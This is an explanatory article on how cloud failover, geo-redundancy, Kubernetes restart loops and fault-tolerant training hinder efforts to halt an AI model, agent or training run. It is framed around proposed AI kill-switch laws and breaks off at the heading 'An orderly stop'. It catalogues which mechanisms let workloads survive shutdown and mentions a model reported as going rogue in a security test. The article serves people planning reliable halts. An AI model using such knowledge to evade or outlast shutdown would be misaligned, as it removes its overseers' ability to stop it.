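# Automatic failover and geo-redundancy as obstacles to halting a cloud workload

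## What it takes to halt a workload that runs in many places

In cloud computing, customers rent computers over a network from a company that runs them in large data centers. A workload is the set of programs and data that does one job for a customer, such as running a shop's website, keeping a bank's ledger, or answering questions with an AI model. Machines in these centers fail routinely, and occasionally a whole building or city loses power. Providers and customers therefore keep copies of a workload in separate places and run software that moves work from a failed site to a working one, a process called failover. Geo-redundancy means keeping the copies so far apart that one disaster cannot reach them all. These measures keep a workload running through failures, but they also make it harder to halt deliberately.

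Halting such a workload became a practical problem in 2026. In July, days after OpenAI said that one of its models had gone rogue in a security test, two members of the US House proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let homeland security officials order models shut down (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Its sponsor was still pressing for passage in late November (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). However, strong AI systems run across many computers, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*).

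### Zones, regions and replicas

The basic unit of cloud geography is the availability zone, or zone, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) defines as one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. A region is a group of zones in one geographic area that runs largely independently of other regions. AWS puts at least three zones in each region, up to about 100 kilometers apart. At that distance, a flood or a failed substation should disable only one zone, but a database can write to two at once with a delay of a few milliseconds. Google Cloud uses the same scheme and advises customers to treat a zone as "a single failure domain", meaning that everything in it may fail together.

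A cloud workload can run in many places. AWS alone lists 124 zones in 39 regions, and S&P Global (2026) counted 238 public cloud regions across six large providers, 7% more than in 2024.

The physical layout of zones also does not always match the definitions. In Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal, Google houses three zones in only one or two physical data centers, so shutting down one building there can shut down more than one zone. Microsoft numbers zones separately for each customer subscription. Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* gives an example in which the same physical zone is zone 2 for one subscription and zone 3 for another. An order to "switch off zone 2" would therefore refer to different buildings depending on the subscription.

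Whatever a customer creates in one AWS region exists in another only if the customer, or a service the customer has chosen, copies it there. This helps anyone planning a halt, because every copy in another region results from a decision somebody made. AWS separates its commercial, Chinese and US government regions more strictly. Credentials from one group do not work in another, so stopping a workload with copies in two groups takes two sets of credentials.

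A replica is one of several running copies of a program or stored copies of data. A single running replica of a large AI model may take up more than one machine. Kubernetes, the widely used open-source software for running programs on many machines, has an extension for this, and Kubernetes' *LeaderWorkerSet* describes how it manages a group of programs on several machines as one unit. The sample configuration in *LWS*, part of the documentation for the open-source model-serving program vLLM, uses a group of two machines with eight graphics processors (GPUs) each. *Multi-Node Serving Orchestration*, from the related project llm-d, describes "all-or-nothing failure and restart semantics". Shutting down one machine therefore stops the whole replica, but the software then rebuilds all of it.

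Suppose a model runs on 900 replicas, with 100 in each of three zones in each of three regions, and its users need 600 at the busiest hour. If one zone goes offline, 800 replicas remain. If a whole region goes offline, 600 remain, which is just enough to meet peak demand. The owners bought the extra 300 for this purpose. If two regions go offline, the remaining 300 can meet only half of peak demand, though they may be enough at four in the morning.

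### Control plane and data plane

Cloud engineers also divide the software into a control plane, which creates, changes and deletes cloud resources, and a data plane, which does the daily work of resources that already exist. The terms come from network routers, in which one part supplies the rules for moving packets and another moves them. To start a virtual machine (a rented share of a physical computer), the control plane has to find a host with room, allocate a network connection, prepare storage, generate credentials and set firewall rules. Once the machine is running, it belongs to the data plane.

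Control planes have more components than data planes and fail more often, so AWS builds its data planes to keep working without them, an example of what it calls static stability. Existing machines keep running even when nobody can create, change or delete anything. A virtual machine can also reboot without the control plane.

Suppose somebody disables the control plane in all three regions of the example. No new virtual machines can start, but the 900 existing replicas keep answering requests, and the usual way of deleting them is gone. Whoever disabled the control plane must now stop the replicas another way, such as by cutting their power. If the power returns while the machines still hold their old settings, some replicas may restart. It usually makes more sense to delete the replicas through the control plane first and then disable it.

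### Halts and outages

A halt is a state in which no copy of the workload runs and none will start without a new human decision. The definition has to be this strict because the popular term, "kill switch", is loose. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) lists what a kill switch would shut off among the points that lawmakers have left unclear. Closing all user accounts, for instance, is not a halt, because it leaves 900 replicas loaded and ready. Deleting the model goes further than a halt, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

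An outage can look exactly like the first minute of a halt, since the machines are off and don't respond. The difference is what the surrounding software does next. When a zone fails, Microsoft automatically moves the work of services that customers have spread across zones, but it leaves customers to move resources they have tied to a single zone. Google Cloud tells customers who want to survive the loss of a region to bring up their application in another one "manually or automatically". All of this software acts on the fact that a program no longer responds, which is the same whether a transformer burned out or an engineer shut the program down under a court order.

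Redundancy thus puts two obstacles in the way of a halt, and they call for different work. The first is that copies are already running elsewhere. Cutting power to one region of the example leaves 600 copies running in six other zones, which somebody also has to reach. The second is that a restart controller, meaning any program that starts a replacement when a copy disappears, may replace the copies that were lost. If it is configured to keep the total at 900, it will try to start 300 new replicas in the surviving regions, 50 in each zone, and will succeed wherever machines are free.

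Either obstacle can occur alone. A restart controller will bring back a program even if it runs on only one machine. Nine hundred replicas that engineers started by hand, with no controller, will stay stopped once somebody has stopped them all. Most large services present both obstacles, and automatic restart remains a problem after an operator has stopped every copy. If the operator stops all nine zones at two o'clock but forgets one controller, the service may be working again by three.

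### What a workload needs in order to return

A replacement copy needs program files, most importantly the weights if the workload is an AI model. It also needs free machines of the right kind, credentials (digital keys that prove a person or program is allowed to start those machines), and saved state if the workload depends on it. If any one of these is missing from every location, no useful copy can start.

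The four are not equally easy to withhold. Weights are files with backups, and a service in three regions will usually hold at least one set in each. An operator who must preserve the weights as evidence cannot erase them, and has to block access to them instead. Free machines belong to a pool that the provider shares among many customers, and emptying the pool would hurt all of them. Credentials are the most convenient to withhold, because an operator can revoke them centrally and fast. Salesforce's MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, according to Axios, blocks the credentials an AI agent needs for its task.

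Revoking a controller's permission to launch machines prevents it from starting new copies, but it doesn't stop the 900 already running, because a running machine doesn't need the credential that started it. Saved state is harder to generalize about, since workloads range from having almost none to consisting almost entirely of it.

### Three kinds of workload

A model that answers requests keeps little or nothing from one request to the next, so one replica can stand in for another. AWS's *Global cross-Region inference* describes an option that lets a request made in one region run in any supported commercial region in the world. Customers who try to block certain regions by name can miss this traffic, because one of the permission checks gives the region as "unspecified". Replicas can also run on different hardware. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind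 Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and has to validate every infrastructure change on each of them. A procedure for stopping the model would presumably have to be validated on each of them too.

A training run, the long computation that produces a model's weights, used to be far easier to interrupt. Ordinarily, all chips advance in lockstep, and one failure stalls the run until engineers or software restart it from saved state. Newer elastic methods drop the broken part and, after a pause, continue on fewer chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Google to remove that pause. The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. A small central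 program, the synchronizer, collects pieces of the copies, merges them and sends the result back. It waits only for a minimum number of learners, called a quorum, which was one in most of the experiments.

The team tested the design against simulated failures. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so that in a cluster of 1.2 million chips one fails about every 26 seconds. Under those conditions, a single elastic run made progress 59% of the time. With eight learners the figure rounded to 100%, and the trained models scored about as well. Because the failures were simulated and the real hardware numbered only thousands of chips, the results are evidence about the design more than about industry practice. Even so, the design would make a workload harder to halt. If each of the eight learners sat at a different site, switching off seven sites would slow the run without ending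 it, and a learner that came back could copy the current state from the survivor. Stopping the synchronizer would not be enough either, because in the algorithm as written a learner never waits for the synchronizer, so the groups would go on computing separately.

Douillard and colleagues also tried borrowing idle chips for part of the day, going from four learners to as many as sixteen and back. A list of the sites used in such a run could be out of date within hours.

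An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task, using tools to run code, edit files and call other services. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that the company first put everything for one agent into a single container (an isolated environment for running programs), and lost the agent's session whenever the container failed. Its engineers then split the agent into parts. A log outside the program records every event, a loop called the harness passes messages between the model and its tools, and a separate container runs the code. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new container. The keys to outside services are stored in a vault that the agent's code cannot reach.

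The design solves an engineering problem, but it leaves very little that an outsider could usefully switch off. Destroying the container removes only one of the agent's tools, and destroying the harness interrupts the agent only briefly if something starts another. Blocking users' incoming traffic would leave a model that only answers requests with nothing to do, but it may not affect the agent, which makes its own outgoing connections. A halt has to prevent new harnesses from opening the log, and it should revoke the keys in the vault. Stopping the underlying model also freezes the agent, but only until the model is back, and any code the agent has already started may keep running in the meantime.

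### Who is doing the halting

How much these obstacles matter depends on whether the operator, the company that runs the workload, is willing to halt it. A willing operator can switch off its own restart controllers and then delete the replicas through the control plane. OpenAI has been preparing for that role. Axios reports that when OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Hall writes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that stopping a model can be "surprisingly simple" where a company controls the servers.

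Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall that companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would lose them money and set them back against competitors. If an operator refuses, officials would have to go to the cloud provider or to the power and network connections of each site. Someone who controls only those connections faces both obstacles, because copies keep running elsewhere and the failover controllers stay active until somebody disables them.

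An operator may also want to halt a workload but be unable to. It may not know where every copy is running, an intruder may have changed the credentials, or the control plane may be down when the operator tries to stop the workload. If the operator in the example lost access to one region, it could stop 600 replicas within minutes, but the other 300 would keep answering requests. A restart controller in that region could also add more replicas as long as the region had free machines.

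## How traffic is moved away from a dark site

In the example of 900 replicas, the three regions are East, Central and West, and East loses power at the busiest hour. Every request that East's replicas were handling fails. East's users then have to reach Central or West, and in most large services software redirects them without any human decision. The software can change the address that users look up, move an address they already have to another region, or keep that address and send its requests to a different region.

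### Changing the address users look up

Programs normally reach a service by its name. The domain name system (DNS) turns the name into a network address, and the user's computer or internet provider stores the answer for a set period, the time to live (TTL), before asking again. To keep the service reachable when a region is lost, a DNS provider can run health checks, in which machines around the world send small test requests to each region. If a region stops responding, the DNS provider answers with another region's address.

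Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, sends a health check every 10 or 30 seconds. According to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*, a checker must connect to a web server within four seconds and get a valid reply within two more. By default, a checker reports an outage after three failures in a row. Route 53 drops the region from its answers only when no more than 18% of the checkers still report it healthy.

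The low threshold keeps a local network fault from triggering failover, and it would also keep a partial block from doing so. If one country's authorities blocked East's address at the border, users there would lose access to East. But as long as enough checkers elsewhere could connect, Route 53 would keep giving out East's address and no traffic would move.

When a region really is dark, a simple sum gives the time until its users have moved:

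failover time ≈ check interval × failures required + TTL

AWS advises a DNS TTL of 60 seconds for failover. Microsoft's Azure Traffic Manager tolerates three failed health checks by default and acts on the fourth. Microsoft's worked example uses a TTL of 30 seconds.

| Service and settings | Detection | TTL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route 53, standard checks | 30 s × 3 | 60 s | 150 s |
| Route 53, fast checks | 10 s × 3 | 60 s | 90 s |
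| Traffic Manager, standard checks | 30 s × 4 | 30 s | 150 s |
| Traffic Manager, fast checks | 10 s × 4 | 30 s | 70 s |

The totals are approximate. They assume that the region went dark just after a successful check, and they leave out the few seconds that a checker waits before it records a failure. Many users move sooner because their stored answer was about to expire. Others take much longer because DNS failover relies on other people's computers to discard old answers on time, and some don't. Google Cloud's *Application capacity optimizations with global load balancing* warns that a small amount of traffic keeps going to the old servers well after the TTL should have run out everywhere.

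Two and a half minutes leaves little time to halt the workload one region at a time. If the team needs ten minutes to get from East to Central, most of East's users will be on Central and West long before the team arrives. The checks also continue after a region has failed, and traffic returns once they succeed again. If engineers switch East back on to copy evidence, it could be serving the public within minutes unless they have first taken it out of DNS.

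Some DNS failover requires a person to act. AWS's *Creating Disaster Recovery Mechanisms Using Amazon Route 53* recommends more direct control where a standby region needs preparation, such as a database switch, before it can take users. In one of its designs, the health check looks for a particular file in the standby region, and traffic moves only after an operator creates it. Traffic Manager can tie each part of the world to a single site, in which case users are not sent elsewhere if their site goes dark.

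### Keeping the address and changing what is behind it

A service can avoid the wait for stored answers to expire by keeping the same address. In anycast, many sites announce one network address, and the internet's routers send each user's traffic to the nearest site. Abley and Lindqvist (2006) wrote recommendations on the technique for the internet's standards body. If one site stops announcing the address, the routers send its traffic to the next nearest. Open connections may break because the new site has no record of them.

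Google Cloud combines anycast with a global load balancer, which is software that distributes requests among regions. The user's connection ends at a front-end server, which opens a second connection to the replica that will handle the request, often in a different place. The front ends continually receive data on which regions have healthy machines with spare capacity. Normally a request goes to the nearest region. When East goes dark, its requests go to the next nearest region until that region is full, and the excess goes to the third. If more than half of a region's machines fail their health checks, Google Cloud starts moving some traffic away even if the remaining machines could handle all of it.

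This is much faster than DNS. In July 2026, Google added automatic failover between regions to Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs without requiring them to manage machines. It should shift traffic within seconds, according to *Google adds failover for multi-region Cloud Run services* (Tarre, 2026). Cutting the power in East doesn't affect front ends elsewhere, so a user may notice only one failed request and slightly slower replies.

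A service can also have both kinds of failover, one on top of the other. Google Cloud's *Failover for global external Application Load Balancers* describes a setup in which health checks from three regions monitor the global load balancer. If the checks from two regions fail, DNS sends users to separate regional load balancers. An operator who disabled the global load balancer to cut off users would trigger the switch to the regional ones.

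### Overload in the regions that remain

Moved traffic adds to the load on the surviving regions. Suppose each replica can handle one unit of demand. At the busiest hour, users generate 600 units, 200 near each region, so each region's 300 replicas are two-thirds busy. After East goes dark, the 600 replicas in Central and West can just handle the demand if the load splits evenly.

East's traffic may not split evenly. One of Traffic Manager's routing methods sends each user to the closest working region, so when a region fails, Microsoft explains, its users move to the next closest. If that is Central for all of East's users, Central has 400 units of demand on 300 replicas, while West still has 100 replicas to spare. If Central then collapses and fails its own checks, all 600 units would land on West's 300 replicas. The loss of one region would have brought down the service even though the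 owners had bought enough capacity to survive it. A global load balancer that sends the overflow to West would avoid this.

If two regions go dark, the third is overloaded however well the software distributes requests. A well-prepared service quickly rejects the excess and continues to serve about half of its users, but an unprepared one may serve far fewer. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a cluster that handles 1,000 requests a second until another cluster fails and the load rises to 1,200. Servers in the first cluster then start to crash or miss deadlines, and successful replies fall well below 1,000 a second. Such a failure can spread through a whole service in a couple of minutes.

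Users and their apps add to the load by retrying failed requests. After the game Pokémon GO launched in 2016, phones retried at the same moments, causing spikes of 20 times the previous worldwide peak, according to Google's *Managing Load*. Demand may also have to fall much further than it rose before a service recovers. In an example from *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second crashes at 11,000. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy at any moment, demand has to drop to about 1,000 requests a second before the service stabilizes.

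Replicas overloaded in this way still have their machines and files and can recover when enough users give up, so the overload is less helpful than it might look to someone who wants the workload stopped. An operator who sees Central go quiet also can't tell from the traffic alone whether colleagues have shut it down or it has collapsed.

### When every region looks unhealthy

If the collapse reaches every region, or if someone has stopped them all, health checks can no longer help choose among them, and several systems ignore the checks. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* describes a "mode of last resort" in which Route 53 treats every address as healthy once all of them have failed. In its example, one of three sites fails from overload, the other two fail under the extra load, and Route 53 goes back to sending users to all three. Traffic Manager does the same, and so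 do the load balancers that AWS customers use inside a region. AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target groups* says that such a load balancer "fails open", meaning that it keeps sending requests to every machine.

This design exists because health checks are sometimes wrong. A mistaken firewall rule can block the checkers while users still get through, and for the business, an answer that may work is better than none.

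An operator cannot take the service offline by making all its replicas fail their health checks, for instance by blocking the checkers' addresses. This moves traffic away from East and Central while West still looks healthy. When West fails too, traffic returns to all three regions, and replicas that are still running will answer it.

After a real halt, the same behavior gives users the addresses of dead replicas. This is harmless in itself, but if someone restarts a few replicas by mistake, those replicas may receive some users' requests before they have passed any check.

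### Rerouting requests for AI models

A customer can benefit from geo-redundancy without running any replicas. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models, offers "inference profiles" that specify a model and the regions where requests for it may run. In an example from AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent to Northern Virginia under a US profile may run there, in Ohio or in Oregon. AWS charges about 10% less for requests under a worldwide profile. With either type of profile, a request can run in a region that the customer has never enabled.

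AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* describes the choice of region as a way to optimize performance. Presumably the software that makes this choice also skips dark regions. The request still has to enter through the region the customer called, so a customer whose usual region is dark would have to call another one.

A list of the regions where the model might run can go out of date, because AWS adds new regions to the global profiles as they open. The regions in a geographic profile never change once AWS has created it. The customer's activity log shows an investigator which regions processed past requests. AWS keeps that log in the region where the request entered, so it would be sensible to copy it before shutting that region down.

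Customers can block regions with an access policy, but this is a clumsy way to stop using a model. If a customer in the example blocks Ohio, requests that AWS tries to send there fail, while others may still succeed in Virginia or Oregon. Blocking all three would end that customer's use of the profile, but the model would keep running for everyone else.

### How an operator turns rerouting off

An operator may want to keep traffic where it is or send it nowhere, and these require different settings. Engineers sometimes keep traffic in place during a failure, as AWS's did when they switched off automatic failover during the October 2025 outage. In Traffic Manager, the option "Always serve traffic" disables a site's health checks, so its users stay with it even if it is dark. Disabling the site removes it from DNS answers, and disabling the whole profile, the group of sites behind one name,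 leaves that name without any address.

Route 53's settings are easier to get wrong. AWS's *Values that you specify when you create or update health checks* explains that disabling a health check does not stop traffic to the region, because Route 53 treats a disabled check as permanently healthy. To stop the traffic, the operator has to invert the check, so that healthy counts as unhealthy. But inverting the checks for all three regions would make every region look unhealthy and trigger the mode of last resort. Deleting the DNS records is a better way to cut off the whole service.

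Deleting the DNS records that direct failover requires Route 53's control plane, which runs only in Northern Virginia. Health checks and DNS answers belong to the data plane, which AWS spreads around the world. If Northern Virginia were dark, automatic failover would therefore continue while nobody could edit the records. When the control plane is working, a change usually takes less than a minute to spread, according to AWS's *Best practices for Amazon Route 53 DNS*, and cached DNS answers then have to expire.

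AWS also sells on/off switches for traffic that avoid this dependence. They run in five regions and work as long as three are available. Customers can add safety rules to them, and AWS suggests one that limits how many copies of an application anyone can take offline at a time. This rule makes sense in normal operation, but during a halt it could stop the operator from taking the last few copies offline until somebody changed the rule.

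On Google Cloud, the operator can set a region's capacity to zero. Google Cloud's *Request distribution for external Application Load Balancers* recommends this over making machines fail their health checks.

### Blocking users without stopping programs

None of these settings stops a replica, and rerouting can't start one because it only directs requests to programs that are already running. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* recommends that health checks first shift the load to machines the customer has already set up, and that a separate service then replace the lost machines. Turning off rerouting therefore doesn't prevent that service from replacing them.

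During Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021, most people could not reach the service even though parts of it still worked. After a faulty change to its internal network, Facebook stopped announcing the routes to its DNS servers. Its domain name was unavailable from about 15:50 to 21:20 UTC, according to Martinho and Strickx in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, and DNS services worldwide received 30 times their usual number of queries as people and apps kept trying to connect. Loyola University Chicago's *Facebook Outage of 2021* notes that one of the company's web addresses was reachable for much of that time. Almost nobody could find it, because stored DNS answers had expired after 300 seconds.

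An operator who withdrew the name of the 900-replica service would get a similar result. Ordinary users would lose access within minutes, but anyone who had noted a working address could still connect. Withdrawing the addresses as well would block connections from the public internet, though programs inside the provider's network might still reach the replicas. This would not halt the model, but it may be a useful first step if the model only answers requests, since it quickly ends most of the model's effect on the outside world and is easy to reverse.

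Blocking incoming traffic does much less to stop an agent, although it can affect the agent's own calls to the underlying model. If those calls use the service's public name, withdrawing the name would interrupt the agent, but if East went dark, failover would redirect the calls to another region, as it does for other users. If the agent calls the model through a private address inside the data center, changes to public DNS would not affect those calls.

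## How killed programs are restarted automatically

A halt also has to stop the 900 replicas themselves, and the restart controllers that would replace them are usually part of Kubernetes. Kubernetes manages machines in groups called clusters, and a cluster is normally within one region. In the example, East, Central and West would each have one cluster with 300 replicas. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each replica fills one machine.

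### A loop that compares and corrects

Kubernetes works from stored records of what should run. East's record, of a type called a Deployment, would name the program, the hardware it needs and the number of copies, 300. A controller compares that number with the copies that exist and acts on the difference:

```
repeat forever:
    desired = number of copies in the stored record
    running = number of copies that exist now
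    if running < desired: start (desired - running) copies
    if running > desired: delete (running - desired) copies
```

Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares this control loop to a thermostat, which turns the heating on or off until the room reaches the set temperature.

The control loop replaces missing replicas regardless of why they are missing, even if the controller was off when they disappeared. If an operator switches the controller off and deletes 100 replicas, it will create 100 new ones when someone switches it back on.

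LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* explains that the control plane's API server, through which people and programs read and change the records, doesn't determine what should run. The scheduler picks a machine for each copy but doesn't create the copy. If an operator disabled only the scheduler, new copies would therefore still be created and would wait to start until it came back.

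### When one program dies

Kubernetes runs each replica in a pod, a group of one or more containers on the same machine. On every machine, a supervisor program called the kubelet starts the containers and restarts them if they stop. If an engineer logs in to one of East's machines and kills the model server, the kubelet immediately restarts it on the same machine.

If the server keeps exiting, the kubelet waits longer before each restart. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* gives the delays as 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, up to a maximum of five minutes, and says they reset after ten minutes of normal running. A script that killed the server the moment it came back would have to kill it 16 more times in the first hour.

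By default, the kubelet restarts a container even if it exited without an error, and a Deployment allows no other setting. Batch jobs, which end when their task is done, are easier to stop because Kubernetes by default marks them as failed after six retries and then leaves them down until somebody intervenes.

An operator can prevent the kubelet from restarting the program by deleting the whole pod. By default, the program then has 30 seconds to shut down. But the Deployment's controller counts 299 copies and creates another pod, possibly on a different machine.

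### When a machine goes silent

A power cut to one of East's machines stops the kubelet too, so the repair has to come from the control plane. Each kubelet normally sends a heartbeat every ten seconds. According to Kubernetes' *Node Status*, the control plane marks a machine's condition as "Unknown" after 50 seconds without one. It then leaves the machine's pods alone for another 300 seconds, a default set out in Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations*, before it marks them for deletion and the controller replaces them:

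time to replacement ≈ 50 s + 300 s = 350 s

The new copy still has to load the model's weights before it can answer requests. Customers can change the five-minute wait for each program, and one example in the documentation sets it to 6,000 seconds for an application with a lot of data on its machine.

Deleting the virtual machine can bring a replacement sooner. When a machine stops responding, the control plane checks with the cloud provider whether it still exists. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, if the machine is gone, the control plane removes it from the cluster's list, which also removes its pods.

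Cutting the network is worse because it can increase the number of copies. A machine that has lost contact with the control plane keeps running its pods, and Kubernetes cannot deliver the order to delete them until contact returns. Six minutes after someone unplugs a machine's network cable, East could have 301 replicas, one of them on a machine that nobody can manage remotely.

Kubernetes also limits how fast it clears unresponsive machines, normally to one every ten seconds, in case the fault lies in the network. If all 100 machines in one of East's zones stop responding, the last replacement is due about 22 minutes after the power cut. If only 60 of the 100 stop responding, the rate drops to one machine every 100 seconds, because Kubernetes slows down when at least 55% of a zone's machines, but not all of them, are unhealthy. The last replacement would then come more than an hour and a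 half after the power cut.

If every machine in a cluster stops responding while the control plane keeps running, Kubernetes treats this as a connection problem and doesn't evict programs from any of them. The workload may look halted, but evictions resume once some machines start responding again. In a cluster of 300 machines, an operator who turned on one to copy its logs could therefore cause Kubernetes to replace the programs from the other 299, if the cluster had the capacity to run them.

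### Programs with a stored identity

Databases and similar programs often run as a StatefulSet, in which each copy has a fixed number and its own storage. Kubernetes guarantees that at most one copy with a given number runs at a time, because two copies acting as the same database member could overwrite each other's data.

The control plane does not replace a StatefulSet's copy on a machine that has stopped responding, because it cannot distinguish a dead machine from one that is merely out of contact. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, it creates a replacement only after the machine reconnects and confirms that it has stopped the program, the machine's record is removed from the cluster, or a user forces the deletion without confirmation.

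Cutting a database machine's power can therefore work better as a halt than deleting the machine. The power cut stops the old copy, and a new one cannot start while the provider still lists the machine. Deleting the machine through the provider removes that listing, so a new copy can start. Unplugging only the network achieves little because the old copy keeps running.

### When a whole cluster goes dark

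If East loses its machines and its control plane together, nothing in East can start replacements, and the controllers in Central and West have no record of East's 300 replicas. Those replicas stay down unless software above the clusters reassigns them. But a power cut alone is not enough to halt the service. If East's disks survive, its database still specifies 300 replicas, and the control loop starts them again when the power returns, without any human decision.

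East can also lose its control plane while its machines stay on, for instance because the cluster's database no longer has a majority of its replicas running. Each kubelet still restarts a server that crashes, but if a machine fails, nothing replaces the copy it was running until the control plane recovers.

### Layers that can undo a stop

Kubernetes controllers are only part of the system that restarts programs. Many companies keep their Kubernetes records as files in a repository, a shared store that tracks every change, and use a tool such as Argo CD or Flux to apply them to the cluster. Engineers can set the tool to reverse any change that did not come from the repository. A machine autoscaler rents more machines when the current ones have no room for waiting copies of a program. Some companies also run a scheduler that divides work among several clusters.

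| Layer | What it brings back | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Process supervisor (kubelet) | A program that has exited, on the same machine | Delete the pod |
| Kubernetes controller | A missing copy, anywhere in the cluster | Set the number of copies to zero |
| Machine autoscaler | Machines for copies that are waiting | Set its upper limit to zero |
| Repository tool | Deleted or altered records | Change the repository, or pause the tool |
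| Multi-cluster scheduler | Copies in another cluster | Set the total to zero |

Suppose an operator starts at the lowest layer. At 14:00 she deletes one replica in East as a test, and the controller creates another within seconds. At 14:03 she deletes the Deployment itself. Kubernetes removes its 300 pods, her screen shows zero by 14:04, and she turns to Central. The repository tool compares the cluster with its files every five minutes. At 14:05 it finds the Deployment missing and recreates it, and the controller creates 300 pods. The machines are still there and empty, so the replicas can start immediately. If the weights take ten minutes to load, East is answering users again at 14:15.

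She could instead have set the Deployment's replica count to zero, but the tool would have changed it back to 300 at the next check. To make the change last, she has to enter zero in the repository or pause the tool before changing the cluster. Even then, a multi-cluster scheduler with a target of 900 might assign 450 replicas each to Central and West.

Each layer resets the layer below to match its own target, so a change to a lower layer lasts only until the layer above next checks. An operator therefore has to start by setting the top layer's target to zero, and can then work downward and remove whatever is left.

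The machine autoscaler doesn't fit neatly into this order because it supplies machines but doesn't control what runs on them. It matters most when someone tries to stop programs by deleting their machines. The controller then creates new copies, which wait for room until the autoscaler rents more machines.

Finding the top layer can be hard. According to the Kubernetes documentation, controllers may run outside the cluster they control, so a search of East's cluster could miss one running elsewhere. An ordinary program can also act as a controller by creating other pods. Deleting a controller's record doesn't always delete the copies it manages. Kubernetes has an option that removes a batch job's record but leaves its pods running, which engineers use to hand the pods over to a new job.

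Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a multi-cluster scheduler that the company used to train its open-weight model Beam. Part of the training used tasks in sandboxes, disposable environments where a model can run code. One Kubernetes control plane couldn't create sandboxes fast enough, so the company spread them over more than 20 clusters in four regions and two clouds. A gateway sends each new sandbox to a suitable cluster, avoiding clusters that fail their health checks. If the chosen cluster rejects the sandbox, the gateway can try others.

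Shutting down one of these clusters would send new sandboxes to the others. Shutting down the gateway would block new sandboxes but leave existing ones running, and requests to delete those go directly to the cluster that holds them. To stop everything, an operator would have to shut down the gateway first and then delete the remaining sandboxes across more than 20 clusters.

### How training runs recover

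Software that restarts a training run also has to restore the run's progress from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and of the run's position in its data. After a failure, the software has to detect the fault, replace the machine, load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved. Large runs fail so often that companies have automated most of these steps.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes the system used by TikTok's Chinese owner. Without special checks, a broken network card might stall a training run for about ten minutes before a timeout reveals it. ByteDance's software checks network hardware every 30 seconds, GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds. It replaces any faulty machine it finds with a standby machine that has already loaded the necessary software.

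The team chooses the number of spares from past failure rates. If X is the number of machines that fail together, modeled as a binomial variable, the pool is the smallest N for which

P(X ≤ N) ≥ 0.99

For a job on 1,024 machines, the pool held four spare machines. Somebody who disabled 50 machines at once would exhaust the pool, but the software would then request the other 46 replacements through the ordinary, slower route. Over three months, a job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

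ByteDance's software also repairs some human errors. If a run keeps crashing after a restart, the software treats a recent code change as the likely cause and returns to an earlier version. If an engineer tried to stop the run by inserting a fatal error, the software might remove it.

Reflection AI reports that Beam's main training run, which used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, recovered from interruptions 103 times, or about once every five hours. The median time from failure to the first new training step was 9.7 minutes. Of this, it took 5.5 minutes to detect the fault, clear the old job and assign machines, and 4.2 minutes to start the training program. The run then took another 34 minutes to return to 90% of its usual efficiency. Two of the 18 machines in each rack served as spares and did less important work until the main job needed them.

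Overall, the run spent 77% of its time on training steps that it kept. This reached 92% in the last few days, after engineers improved the recovery software. In a later stage on about 10,500 GPUs, software resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures without human help. Restarts could get faster still, since *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, found that loading checkpoints used only about a fifth of the storage system's maximum reading speed.

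These figures come from accidental faults, most of which affect only a small part of the cluster. Recovery from a deliberate shutdown of hundreds of machines would presumably take longer. However, Reflection finished the model despite several power failures that made its whole fleet unusable.

At a larger scale, restarting everything after each fault becomes too expensive. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run of that size at Meta would fail every 18 minutes and need up to 10 minutes to recover:

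productive share = (18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

Their alternative divides the GPUs into replicas of several thousand each and places different replicas in different data centers. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, while the others keep training. In a test with about 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall to three minutes, which would raise the productive share to 80%. As with Google's eight learners, switching off one building would slow the run without ending it.

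In Meta's system, a restarting replica copies the current state directly from GPUs in the healthy replicas, so it could rejoin even if the operator had locked the stored checkpoints. ByteDance keeps checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of the training machines. At Reflection AI, a separate program writes the checkpoints and can finish saving one after the training job has crashed, so killing the job may leave a newer checkpoint than the operator expects.

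A job at Reflection crashed partway through its run when the digital credential it used to identify itself to other systems expired. Engineers then made the software wait and try again. The job might now survive a short revocation of its credential, but retrying would not get it past a permanent one.

### An orderly stop

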